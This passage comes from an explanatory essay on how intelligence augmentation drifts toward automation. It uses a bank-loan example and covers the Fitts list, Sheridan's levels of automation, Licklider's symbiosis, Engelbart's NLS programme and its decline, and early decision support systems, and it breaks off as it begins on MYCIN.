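# Intelligence augmentation and its drift toward automation

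## What is intelligence augmentation, and how does it differ from automation?

Intelligence augmentation is the design of machines, in practice mostly computers, to help people understand and do more while still making the decisions themselves. Writers usually contrast it with automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. The idea took shape in computing around 1960, in the work of J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined people and computers as partners, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to improve people's ability to solve complex problems. Since then, many systems built to help people decide have come to act with little human involvement, though others have not. The vocabulary has never settled. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of the field since Licklider, found that some writers treat "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence as the same thing,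 while others warn against confusing such terms.

### One loan, four arrangements

A baker asks a bank for $20,000 to buy an oven. At one bank, a loan officer reads the application, uses a calculator to work out how much of the baker's income the repayments would take, and decides. At a second, software reads the application and recommends approval, and the officer makes the final decision. At a third, the software approves the loan itself and sends the money at five o'clock unless the officer cancels the payment first. At a fourth, the software approves the loan and sends the money within seconds, and the officer may see the loan later in a monthly report.

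The calculator is clearly *augmentation*, because it helps the officer understand the application better and the officer still decides. The recommendation is also augmentation, but only if the officer really uses it to reach a judgement. When the software approves loans itself, the bank has *automated* the approval. *Autonomy* is a separate property, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's decision. The software that pays the baker within seconds has a good deal of autonomy, but a calculator has none, even though it automates long division completely.

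Another set of terms describes the person's role in a decision. The officer is *in the loop* if the software cannot act until the officer approves, *on the loop* if the software acts while the officer watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene before the payment takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the loop metaphor obscures more than it clarifies, and they ask a causal question instead: what happens to the baker's loan if the officer does nothing? If the loan waits, the officer is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the money goes out anyway, the officer is at most a "switch". (They extend "on the loop" to people who review decisions afterwards or set limits beforehand. Under the narrower definition above, an officer who reads about the loan next month was out of the loop for that loan.) One person can hold several of these roles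 at once. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot intervene when the car brakes in an emergency.

Augmentation and automation overlap. *Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), defines automation as any technology that does all or part of a task on the user's behalf, including a calculator. It contrasts power steering, which adds force when the driver turns the wheel, with an automatic gearbox, which changes gear for the driver. The driver still chooses where to go with both, but the gearbox also takes over a small decision that most drivers are probably glad to lose. Nearly every tool that augments somebody includes some automation, so it matters which decisions the person still makes.

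### The Fitts list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is the best-known early attempt to say which work should go to machines. In it, ten psychologists advised a US government board on what people should do in future air traffic control systems. Engineers still call their comparison of people and machines the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts. The psychologists concluded that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular facts to general principles) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively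 (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once.

Some of these entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, the researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them the instrument panel. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft. Other entries, as the authors admitted, were little better than informed opinion. They also limited the list to the machines of their own day, since nobody could foresee what later ones might do.

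That caveat matters more than the entries, because machine learning has since given computers many of the abilities in the human column, including pattern recognition and inductive reasoning. A designer who gives each task to whichever side does it better will keep moving tasks, nearly always from people to machines, because machines improve while human abilities stay roughly the same. By 1962, Fitts himself saw a further difficulty, which was that if psychologists can describe a human skill exactly, engineers can presumably build a machine that has it. If the list is used as a rule for dividing up work, it therefore leads to *drift*, the movement over time of decisions in one kind of work from people to machines.

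Fitts and colleagues did not quite read it that way. They set out four roles that people might have in a future control system: none, in a fully automatic system; monitoring an automatic system; performing certain critical functions in a semi-automatic one; or making most of the decisions with the help of better displays and computers. These are close to the four loan arrangements, in reverse order. Monitoring worried them most. People with nothing to do for long periods grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, they wrote, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot sensibly take over in an emergency. They suggested that machines should instead monitor people and block basic mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same airspace. Part of their advice survives in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation*, which requires designers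 to give users an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, attacked the whole method. (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation changes the work itself and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it, whereas lists of who does what are based on the assumption that a machine can replace a person and leave everything else as it was. For example, when a loan officer gets a recommendation with every application, part of the job becomes judging the software. This is a different skill from judging bakers, and the bank may never have trained anyone in it.

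Later design strategies have not solved this. Besides Fitts's strategy, Hornbæk and colleagues describe two others, automating everything possible and dividing the work in whatever way costs least. When designers automate everything possible, people are left with the functions that were too hard or too expensive to automate. None of the three strategies guarantees that a person keeps the final say.

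### Levels of automation

A list of strengths gives no way to describe arrangements in between, such as the payment that goes out at five unless somebody objects. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, supplied one. They were studying undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance, and they ranked the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer in ten steps. Applied to the baker's loan, the scale in its usual short form runs like this:

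| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the officer makes the whole decision |
| 2 | Sets out every option the bank could offer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Pays out the loan if the officer approves |
| 6 | Pays out after a fixed delay unless the officer vetoes it |
| 7 | Pays out, then informs the officer |
| 8 | Pays out, and informs the officer only if asked |
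| 9 | Pays out, and informs the officer only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the officer |

The officer who receives a recommendation is at level 4, the officer who can veto is at level 6, and the software acting alone is at level 7 or higher. The calculator is hard to place because it does the arithmetic but belongs at level 1 as far as deciding goes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed that kind of problem by splitting the scale into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying out the action. They proposed rating the automation of each stage separately, from low to high. A bank might use software to do almost all the gathering, by pulling the baker's credit record and tax returns, and most of the analysis, by scoring the risk of default. It might keep the decision at level 4 and make the payment automatically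 once the officer has decided. A single rating for that bank would be close to meaningless, because it would hide the fact that a person still makes the decision, which is the stage that matters most to the baker.

MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that makes one distinction clearer than the ten steps do. In its "decision support" mode, the system suggests and the human decides, while in the next mode up the system decides and the human concurs. Both can look identical on a screen, with a recommendation and a button beneath it. A diagram of the software won't show whether the human or the system is making the judgement.

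The most familiar criticism of such scales is that numbering the levels from one to ten makes full autonomy look like the goal and every lower level like a stage on the way. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument Tong summarises, objects that a single scale equates every gain in automation with a loss of human control, so designers who want a more capable machine seem to have no choice but to move towards level 10. He proposes two independent axes, one for automation and one for human control, and tells designers to aim high on both. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation but leaves the photographer fine control of the picture.

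This is a good objection to reading the scale as a forecast, but less clearly an objection to the scale itself. The ten steps don't recommend the top one, and in 1978 engineers had no fully autonomous robots for one-off undersea jobs and did not know how to build them. The 2000 version is explicitly a method for choosing a level. According to Hornbæk and colleagues, its main criterion is the effect on human performance, followed by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. A designer could apply it faithfully and stop at level 4. The camera scores high on both axes because the machine and the photographer make different decisions, with the machine setting the exposure and the photographer choosing the composition. A single decision, such as whether this baker gets this loan, can't be divided this way, because the software either waits for the officer or doesn't.

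Baum and Laux make a narrower criticism, that the scale treats the change between levels 5 and 6 as one more increment. At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. The scale was never meant to mark such differences in kind, however. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether models of this sort, which come from theories of how individuals process information, describe what operators do in complex real systems, where observations often disagree with the predictions. The levels are useful for describing an arrangement, but they are much weaker evidence of how people will behave in it.

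### Whose work counts

Suppose the loan officer had a clerk before the software arrived. The clerk checked the baker's stated income against the tax return, chased missing papers, worked out the ratios and wrote a one-page summary. The software now does all of that in a minute. The officer sees more applications, with better analysis, and still decides every one. The same software augments the officer and automates the clerk's work.

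To a decision-maker, help from a person and help from a machine are interchangeable. Fitts and colleagues made this point in 1951, when they urged giving pilots and controllers every possible aid in analysis and computation, whether provided by "other men or by machines". The clerk also made small decisions, such as which discrepancies to mention and which to dismiss as typing errors. The software now makes those decisions, and the officer may not know that anybody ever made them. So a company that calls its product an assistant may accurately describe what it does for the buyer but leave out the person whose work it has taken over.

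### What would count as collapse

The labels "augmentation" and "automation" depend on whose work one counts, so they cannot settle whether augmentation has become automation. A better test is to follow one decision over time. Augmentation has become automation if the person no longer makes that decision, or makes it only in form. Evidence of this shift in expert systems, hospitals, cockpits and software teams has to show one of those two changes, whatever the makers called their systems.

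The disappearance of the officer's decision is fairly easy to establish, because the bank's records will show when the software began paying out loans without waiting for an officer. It is harder to show that the decision survives in form only, because the officer is still there and still clicks "approve". Baum and Laux hold that such an officer is still a gate in the causal sense but not an overseer, a term they reserve for someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. *Oversight* similarly means a person's actual ability to understand, correct or stop what a system does, as distinct from a formal right to do so.

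A high rate of agreement with software does not prove that a person is merely approving its recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. One officer overturns 15 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5 good ones. Another overturns 20 at random to appear attentive, and can expect to catch fewer than one of the bad ones. Both agree with the software 98 percent of the time, but only the first is exercising judgment. They differ in how often they overturn bad recommendations, and a study that reports only how often people accept the software's advice does not measure that difference.

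Collapse also differs from a person moving up to broader decisions. A loan officer may stop judging single loans and instead set rules for how much the software can lend, to whom, and which applications must still go to a person. Decisions on single loans have drifted to the software, but the officer has taken on a broader decision. Baum and Laux call this kind of control "anticipatory", and they require that the person be able to inspect how the system behaves in operation and revise the limits accordingly, so an officer who wrote the rules once and can no longer see or change their results has not moved up.

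Neither finding shows whether the change did harm. Software that approves loans on its own might make fewer bad loans than the officers did, and a bank that keeps all its officers might still lend badly. The change can also affect officers differently. If forty officers used to judge applications and one of them now writes the lending rules, a person still makes the higher-level decision, but the other thirty-nine no longer make lending decisions. Anyone who claims that people have kept or lost control therefore needs to specify which decision they mean and who used to make it.

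## What did Licklider and Engelbart propose, and what became of it?

### Ashby's amplifier

In 1956, a few years before Licklider and Engelbart wrote their best-known work, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that machines could amplify intelligence. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* explained the idea by comparison with a bulldozer, whose engine multiplies its driver's muscle power.

Ashby's argument starts from the claim that solving a problem is mostly a matter of selection. A random sequence will contain all the answers if it is long enough, so the hard part is picking out the right one. A person can make only so many selections, but can spend some of them on choosing or building a machine that then makes many more. Suppose somebody wants to bring a water bath back to a set temperature 100 times a day for a year. That takes 36,500 corrections, and each one is a choice between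 warming and cooling, or one bit of selection. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the person gets 36,500 bits of selection for 1,000, a gain of about 36 times. (The rest comes from the surroundings, because the thermostat responds to the temperature directly and the person never has to read it.)

The bulldozer is a slightly misleading comparison, because its driver steers all day, whereas nobody steers a thermostat. Ashby's person decides once what sort of device will warm the bath, and then no longer decides when to warm it. This automates many small decisions and leaves the person with one broader one. Ashby was happy to go further, and wondered whether people might build a regulator of far more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society. So the original "intelligence amplifier" did not guarantee that people would go on making the decisions it helped with.

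### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he thought of as work. He soon found that he was mainly keeping records and gave up on doing it in full detail, but the result still bothered him. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) estimates that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think.

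For example, Licklider once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended, to an "embarrassingly great extent", on whether the clerical work was feasible. This finding is arguably more important than the 85 percent figure, because it suggests that a computer could change what he thought about as well as save him time.

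This is weak evidence. Licklider studied only himself, knew the sample was inadequate, and hoped he wasn't typical. The figure also depends on not counting plotting and converting as thinking, although a person who spends hours reconciling six experiments presumably learns something about how they differ. Licklider also spent hours teaching an assistant how to plot graphs, so a machine that plotted them would have taken over some of the assistant's work.

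Licklider proposed a partnership so close that he called it symbiosis, a term from biology. A fig tree depends on one species of insect for pollination, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the fig, so neither species can survive without the other. In his version, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which Licklider thought important because the combined probability of many unlikely events can be large. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs, search, and do the routine work between decisions.

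This resembles the Fitts list, and it too describes the machines of its day. But Licklider also gave the computer a modest part in judgement. When it had enough data, it would use statistics or game theory to make "elementary evaluations" of possible actions. He also expected the person's and the computer's contributions to blend. If both came up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested a course of action that matched the person's hunch, nobody could say neatly which of them had decided. Licklider did not regard this as a problem, but the loan officer's approvals raise the same difficulty.

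The computers of 1960 could not support any of this. A user had to foresee every alternative, write it into the program, and then wait for the result. Licklider imagined directing a battle this way. The commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. It would then deliver twenty feet of paper covered in numbers that only suggested a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle would be over. Licklider wanted a computer that people could consult as quickly as a colleague, even about problems they had not yet formulated.

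### SAGE and the semi-automatic system

One computer system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), already responded to its users immediately. Work on this American air defence network followed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the project, the physicist George Valley visited a radar station soon after the test and found barely trained operators and equipment left over from the Second World War. He then chaired a committee, which calculated that a Soviet bomber could evade radar by flying low for only about a tenth of its journey. The solution was to place many radars close together and have a central computer combine their signals as they arrived. Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot, but in September 1950 a radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts detected a passing aircraft and sent the signal by telephone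 line to an experimental computer called Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its screen.

The finished network cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars and had 22 command centres, each with more than 49,000 vacuum tubes, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). The museum's *A SAGE Defense* lists 23 sites across the United States and Canada. Operators sat at screens that showed all the activity in their part of the sky. They could ask for information about an object, or point a light gun at an aircraft to give it an identification number. By the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles.

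Licklider had systems of this kind in mind when he described what symbiosis was not. In large computer-centred control systems, he wrote, operators were responsible mainly for "functions that it proved infeasible to automate", and the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". He called such systems "semi-automatic" and described them as attempts at full automation that had fallen short. He does not name SAGE in that passage, but "semi-automatic" is part of SAGE's name, he mentions SAGE later in the paper, and Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* lists it among the influences on his thinking.

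The description may not be fair to SAGE. Valley's committee wanted a computer to coordinate the defence, but that doesn't mean it wanted no operators, and "semi-automatic" could have been the plan from the start. SAGE also had much of what Licklider was asking for. An operator could point at a dot on a screen and get an answer straight away, so the equipment was closer to symbiosis than that of a scientist who handed a program to a computing centre and came back the next day. But the operator had no part in formulating the problem. On Licklider's account, the difference between a partner and a leftover operator depends mostly on what work the designers leave to the person, and the same console can serve either.

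### Fifteen years, or 10, or 500

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the functions people then considered their own, though the paper is easy to misread as a manifesto for keeping people in charge. He pointed out that an IBM computer was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. He preferred to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone than argue with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a phrase that includes him among them.

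Licklider claimed that symbiosis would last for a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but those years should be intellectually the most creative in human history. He was confident that the partnership would be valuable while it lasted, but the wide range shows that he had almost no view on how long that would be.

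The same reservation turns up in his division of labour, where people set the goals "at least in the early years". The computer would do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it "profitably" could. He expected it to do this clearly less well than people, but what it can do "profitably" depends on how good the machines are, so its share of the work grows as they improve. The fig tree analogy does not fit this very well, because the tree always depends on its insects, whereas Licklider's computer would need a human partner only until somebody built a better computer. He did not discuss how the interim might end, or whether anybody ought to have a say in ending it.

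### Engelbart's trained person

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, defined his subject as increasing people's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to and find solutions. He credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using the modern computer for this purpose. He also drew on older work by Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 article "As We May Think" imagined a desk that stored documents and the trails between them. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) asked Bush for permission to quote the article at length.

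Engelbart observed that people in a modern society are already heavily augmented, since nobody drives through traffic or calls a committee meeting on native ability alone. He sorted what they rely on into artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language (the concepts and symbols people think with), methodology (their procedures and strategies) and training. He therefore sought to improve the whole system of a trained person and these aids, which he called H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". If this system solves a problem that the person could not have solved alone, the greater intelligence belongs to the whole system. In that sense Engelbart accepted Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier", which he had first rejected because he did not hope to make people themselves more intelligent.

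Engelbart thought of the system's abilities as a hierarchy. Writing a memo requires planning, composing and producing a copy. Producing a copy requires writing individual letters, which are made of pencil strokes. Writing the memo can itself be a step in organising a committee or changing a policy. In each task, a higher-level "executive capability" chooses the steps and their order.

Because complex capabilities are built on simpler ones, a small change to a simple one can greatly alter those above it. Engelbart's example, in 1962, was an imaginary typewriter that printed each character with a hidden code in the ink. The user could run a pen-like reader along a line of text and the machine would type out a copy, much like copying and pasting today. This would reduce retyping, and a writer who could easily rearrange old drafts could also write the first draft in any order, follow a more tangled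 line of thought, keep special files to draw on, and gradually adopt methods that would have been too much trouble before. Licklider had noticed that clerical effort limited which problems he took on. Engelbart offered a theory of why that would be so and what would happen if the effort were reduced.

Engelbart partly tested the theory by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slow and imprecise, and hurrying made the letters bigger. He argued that if this had been humanity's only writing tool, government, commerce and long chains of written reasoning would all have developed differently. That may be true, but the experiment shows only that a bad tool makes writing harder. Engelbart tested a worse tool because it was simpler, but his programme depended on the reverse claim, that a much better tool than the pencil would make people think better. A year later, in *A Conceptual Framework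 for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) asked readers to treat the framework as tentative.

### Improving the tools by using them

Engelbart proposed that four to six people develop tools for their own programming and repeatedly use them to develop better ones, rather than design the right system first and then build it. He called this regeneration. The group would need only enough formal method to tell when they had improved and to compare one improvement with another. If the gains were not obvious after a year or so, they should add more science.

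Engelbart recommended starting with programmers and gave nine reasons. Researchers in augmentation had to write programs anyway, so any success would speed up the research. Programs are also unambiguous, which makes them easier for a computer to work with usefully, and unlike most other complex designs, they can be tested rigorously by asking, "Does it actually work?" The same reasons make programming an equally good choice for the first kind of intellectual work to automate, because a machine can read the material and check the result without help. Engelbart himself imagined programs that modified other programs, and "semi-automatic 'super-compilers'" with which programmer and computer would take turns getting past obstacles.

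A weakness of the plan, easier to see in hindsight, was that people who build a tool and use it all day become very good at it without finding out how hard it is for anyone else. Engelbart partly provided for this by planning a separate group to study potential users and produce practical systems, starting with a general kit called CAUG-I (pronounced "cog-one") that people could extend to suit their own work. He suspected that by that stage, getting the world to accept the new techniques "might in fact be the most critical problem of all."

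### Was the human part permanent?

Licklider expected the human part to shrink and perhaps vanish. Engelbart set no end date for augmentation, and he expected people to keep absorbing better machines into their working methods. He thought the human system would keep improving until every contributing discipline came to a standstill. He never quite claimed that the human part was permanent, but his framework requires it, because an H-LAM/T system without a person is only a set of tools, with nobody's comprehension to improve.

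Keeping a person in the system does not keep every decision with the person, however, as Engelbart's own report shows. In a fictional demonstration, a researcher called Joe shows a visitor around the augmented workplace of the future. Joe wants a name and a definition for a new concept. He starts the process, then answers questions from the computer, which selects each one according to his previous answers. Joe cheerfully explains that the computer is "now in the executive seat". It is choosing the steps and their order, the capability at the top of Engelbart's hierarchy. After about a minute the computer produces a definition. Joe can study it, take it apart and perhaps change it, though he remarks that the definitions are by now "hard to improve". Elsewhere he mentions that the roles "have reversed a little", because people used to add tags to help the computer find its way around a document,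 and now the computer adds them to help people.

Engelbart presents this as a success, and it may well be one. Joe still decided that he wanted a definition, but he no longer chooses how to reach it, and he really judges the result only if he would notice a bad one. Augmentation as Engelbart imagined it therefore includes some drift toward automation, even when the user is skilled and willing.

In the same year as Licklider's paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, raised a problem that neither Licklider's design nor Engelbart's solves. He warned in the journal *Science* that people might be too slow to control their machines. They could be free in theory to criticise what a machine did, but their criticism could come long after it mattered, just as a driver might react only after the car has hit the wall. Licklider also wrote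 about a mismatch of speed, but his concern was cost. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person's thoughts, so many people should share it. Engelbart likewise pictured the computer as a fast helper running between several masters. Sharing keeps an expensive machine busy, but it doesn't help a person whose machine has already acted.

Wiener's remedy was for human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. Engelbart's programme can be read, generously, as an attempt to do this. It would have worked only as long as the machine waited for its user. The machine does wait in every scene of the 1962 report, but nothing in Engelbart's framework requires it to.

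### The laboratory

SRI and the Air Force had jointly funded Engelbart's study, and more research money followed, some of it from Licklider, who in 1962 had become director of the computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Engelbart built up a laboratory at SRI and a system called NLS ("oN-Line System"). The team followed its own advice and used NLS to write its reports to funders about the system.

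In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to a conference audience in San Francisco. Using a mouse his laboratory had invented, he edited text on a screen, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared display with colleagues some thirty miles away. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* uses the demonstration's later nickname, the "Mother of All Demos", and lists the honours Engelbart eventually received, including the Turing Award.

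The laboratory did not last. In the early 1970s several of its leading people left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC. ARPA's funding shrank in the middle of the decade, and in the late 1970s SRI sold the system to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Researchers at PARC built the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a graphical display. Apple took up the approach, and by 1985 its Macintosh had made the graphical interface a commercial success. The mouse spread with the graphical interface, but mostly without the five-key keyset, on which expert NLS users had entered commands with their other hand by pressing keys in combination.

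### Why the programme lost

Alan Kay, who worked on personal computing at PARC, thought Engelbart's system was neglected because it was too hard to learn. Engelbart "was trying to make a violin", Kay said, and most people don't want to learn the violin. The remark is second-hand, taken from Thierry Bardini's history of Engelbart as cited in Macroresilience's 2013 blog essay, *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*. It fits Engelbart's framework fairly well, because training was one of his four means of augmentation and he deliberately designed a system that required skill. He did not expect it to require very much, and in his fictional demonstration people from sociology, law and biology acquire impressive abilities after fifteen hours of instruction. But he invented that figure and had no evidence for it.

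Kay's explanation works better for the mass market than for professionals. Surgeons and violinists spend years learning difficult instruments. Gene Golovchinsky, replying to the essay, objected that a difficult task doesn't need a difficult interface. Landing an aircraft is hard, which is a reason to make the controls easy to use. If that is right, some of the difficulty of NLS was a fault in the product, and a simpler version could have been just as ambitious.

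In *AI and HCI*, a history of artificial intelligence and the study of human-computer interaction (HCI), Grudin (2009) describes the two fields as rivals for funds and students. By his account, AI was the more exciting proposition for most of the 1960s, and Licklider's office funded it lavishly. Project MAC at MIT, for instance, started with $14 million for 1963, in 2009 dollars. This competition may explain why Engelbart's ideas stayed marginal, but it does not explain when his laboratory declined, because AI was also in trouble by the mid-1970s. ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975, and Grudin describes HCI as flourishing in those same years, with influential new groups at PARC, IBM and Bell Labs. That Engelbart's laboratory declined while its field grew suggests a more specific cause, such as the loss of its people to PARC or ARPA's turn in those years towards projects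 with a clear military use.

The economic explanation in Macroresilience is the most sweeping. The essay argues that even professional users don't need to be experts, and that augmenting them is economically irrelevant, because an employer pays for the performance of the whole system. If a smarter machine and a less skilled operator produce more together, the employer will choose that combination, and will also save money on wages and replacements. The evidence is a 1958 study of mechanisation in factories and the author's experience of derivatives trading at investment banks, which had steadily moved the knowledge needed to price and trade derivatives from traders' heads into software.

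This is partly convincing, because it explains why an employer might decline to buy a violin even for employees who would enjoy playing it. But "irrelevant" is too strong. Engelbart's opening example was an architect who designs a building on a screen, looks at it from the road, and checks whether the sun will glare off a window into drivers' eyes. Firms now routinely buy such software, and they still employ architects to use it. The argument does show that an employer who cares only about output has little reason to pay for a skill twice when a machine can supply it as well as a person can. The essay also acknowledges that somebody must still take over when the machine fails, and that an operator who rarely does anything may not be up to it.

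Engelbart agreed that the whole system should be optimised. He wrote constantly about systems, and his hierarchy didn't specify how much of the work the artifacts should do. But he disagreed about what counted as the system's output. He included the comprehension that the person gained, because that was half the purpose. An employer is usually paid for the building or the trade, and the employee's comprehension matters only so far as it improves them. A programme that measured success by what people came to understand was therefore always likely to depend on patrons who wanted that for its own sake, and by the mid-1970s Engelbart no longer had any.

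### Two fields

By then AI researchers, who made machines more capable, and HCI researchers, who studied how people used them, were becoming separate professions. This puzzled Grudin, an HCI researcher who spent years working among AI groups, because both fields deal with computing and intelligent behaviour and both claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders. But AI came out of mathematics and engineering, and its researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence. Governments paid for their costly machines with a distant goal in view. HCI came largely out of psychology, and its researchers worked on products that ordinary people were about to buy.

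The forecasts made cooperation harder. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Anyone who believed that had little reason to spend those years improving screen layouts and command names, because intelligent machines would soon solve any remaining problems of interaction. Licklider had accepted nearly the same date, 1980, but concluded that the years until then were worth using well. As director at ARPA, he nonetheless funded a great deal of AI research by people more confident than he was.

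Grudin argues that AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) flourished at alternating times. During a lull in AI around 1960, Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for its big computers and let a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, use them to write Sketchpad, which included the first graphical user interface. AI then boomed until the early 1970s, collapsed while HCI grew, and recovered after Japan announced a large AI programme in 1981. During that recovery, the American research consortium MCC turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. When AI funding shrank again around 1990, computer science departments hired HCI researchers. The pattern is suggestive but not entirely regular, since the Macintosh succeeded in the middle of the 1980s AI boom, and by Grudin's own account that success brought computer scientists into HCI.

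A few people switched sides between artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation. One was Terry Winograd, who features prominently in the journalist John Markoff's 2015 book on the rivalry between the two. Around 1970 Winograd had written one of the most admired AI programs of its time, which followed typed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world. By the mid-1980s he had concluded that such programs did not understand language as people do, and that researchers would do better to design computers as tools for people. He later taught HCI at Stanford, where he advised Larry Page, who left to co-found Google. Winograd's argument for switching rested largely on what machines could not do, so improvements in machines can weaken it.

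### What survived

Engelbart predicted in 1962 how his ideas would spread if nobody organised the effort. Equipment for copying and rearranging text would reach the market slowly, people would change their habits a little at a time, and buyers for anything more radical would appear only gradually. He expected an active research programme to be faster, because it would redesign language, methods and training along with the machines. The programme lost its funding, and his ideas spread roughly as he had predicted they would without it.

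Interactive computing succeeded. Hundreds of millions of people now have the typewriter Engelbart imagined, and the plotting that took Licklider hours takes seconds. But they acquired the artifacts without most of the rest of Engelbart's programme. Few offices have anything like his second research group, which would study how the staff think and build them better ways to do it. The Doug Engelbart Institute maintains that research and the market fell far short of the potential he had laid out. The institute isn't neutral, but its point is fair, if limited. We can't tell from the spread of personal computers whether the full programme would have worked, because hardly anyone has tried it at scale.

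The success of interactive computing did not settle who would make the decisions. An architect can use a computer that responds immediately to try out twenty designs, but a loan officer can also use one to approve a batch of recommendations without reading them.

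## What happened to expert systems and decision support?

### A line that moves

By 1970, companies had been buying computers for fifteen years without much change in how their managers made decisions. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton, of MIT's business school, attributed this to the lack of a scheme for identifying which decisions a computer could help with. They offered one in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), and it became the founding theory of *decision support systems*, software that gives a decision-maker data, models or recommendations but leaves the decision to them.

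Gorry and Scott Morton divided a decision into three phases, which they took from Herbert Simon: noticing that a decision is needed, working out the possible responses, and choosing one. If somebody can write down a procedure for all three, the decision is *structured*, and a computer can make most or all of it. If nobody can for any of them, the computer can only supply data and display it well. Semi-structured decisions lie in between, and Gorry and Scott Morton thought interactive computers had their greatest potential there. Surprisingly for the founders of decision support, they suggested that when a problem is hard to find but easy to solve, the manager and the computer might search for it together and the computer might then choose the solution.

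Gorry and Scott Morton's clearest example is reordering stock. In most firms, a well-paid middle manager used to decide when to reorder a part and how many to buy, and doing it well could make a big difference to profits. Then firms adopted a formula that balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods. If a firm sells D units a year, each order costs K dollars to place, and keeping one unit in stock for a year costs h dollars, the cheapest order size is the square root of 2DK/h. A firm that sells 1,000 units a year and pays $20 per order and $4 to store a unit for a year should buy 100 at a time. Gorry and Scott Morton thought that, for standard items, the formula did better on average than most managers.

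The line between structured and unstructured decisions was therefore "moving down over time", as people came to understand more decisions well enough to hand them over to computers. Building decision support speeds this up, because much of the same work goes into automating a decision. To help a manager decide, analysts have to find out how the manager decides and turn it into a model, and if the model is good enough, the manager may no longer be needed. Fitts had seen the same difficulty with human skills in 1962.

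This did not worry Gorry and Scott Morton, who believed that managers had an infinite supply of problems, with ten more waiting for every one they solved. That may be true of managers in general, but it is less reassuring for a manager whose main skill was reordering stock. The theory also shows only that structured decisions *can* move to the computer, not how fast they will move or whether anybody will want them to. Soon afterward, a computer proved able to make one medical decision rather well, but doctors kept making it themselves.

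### One rule from MYCIN

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to reach a conclusion in a narrow field. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Its instructions, reproduced in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, described it as designed to "advise" the doctor.

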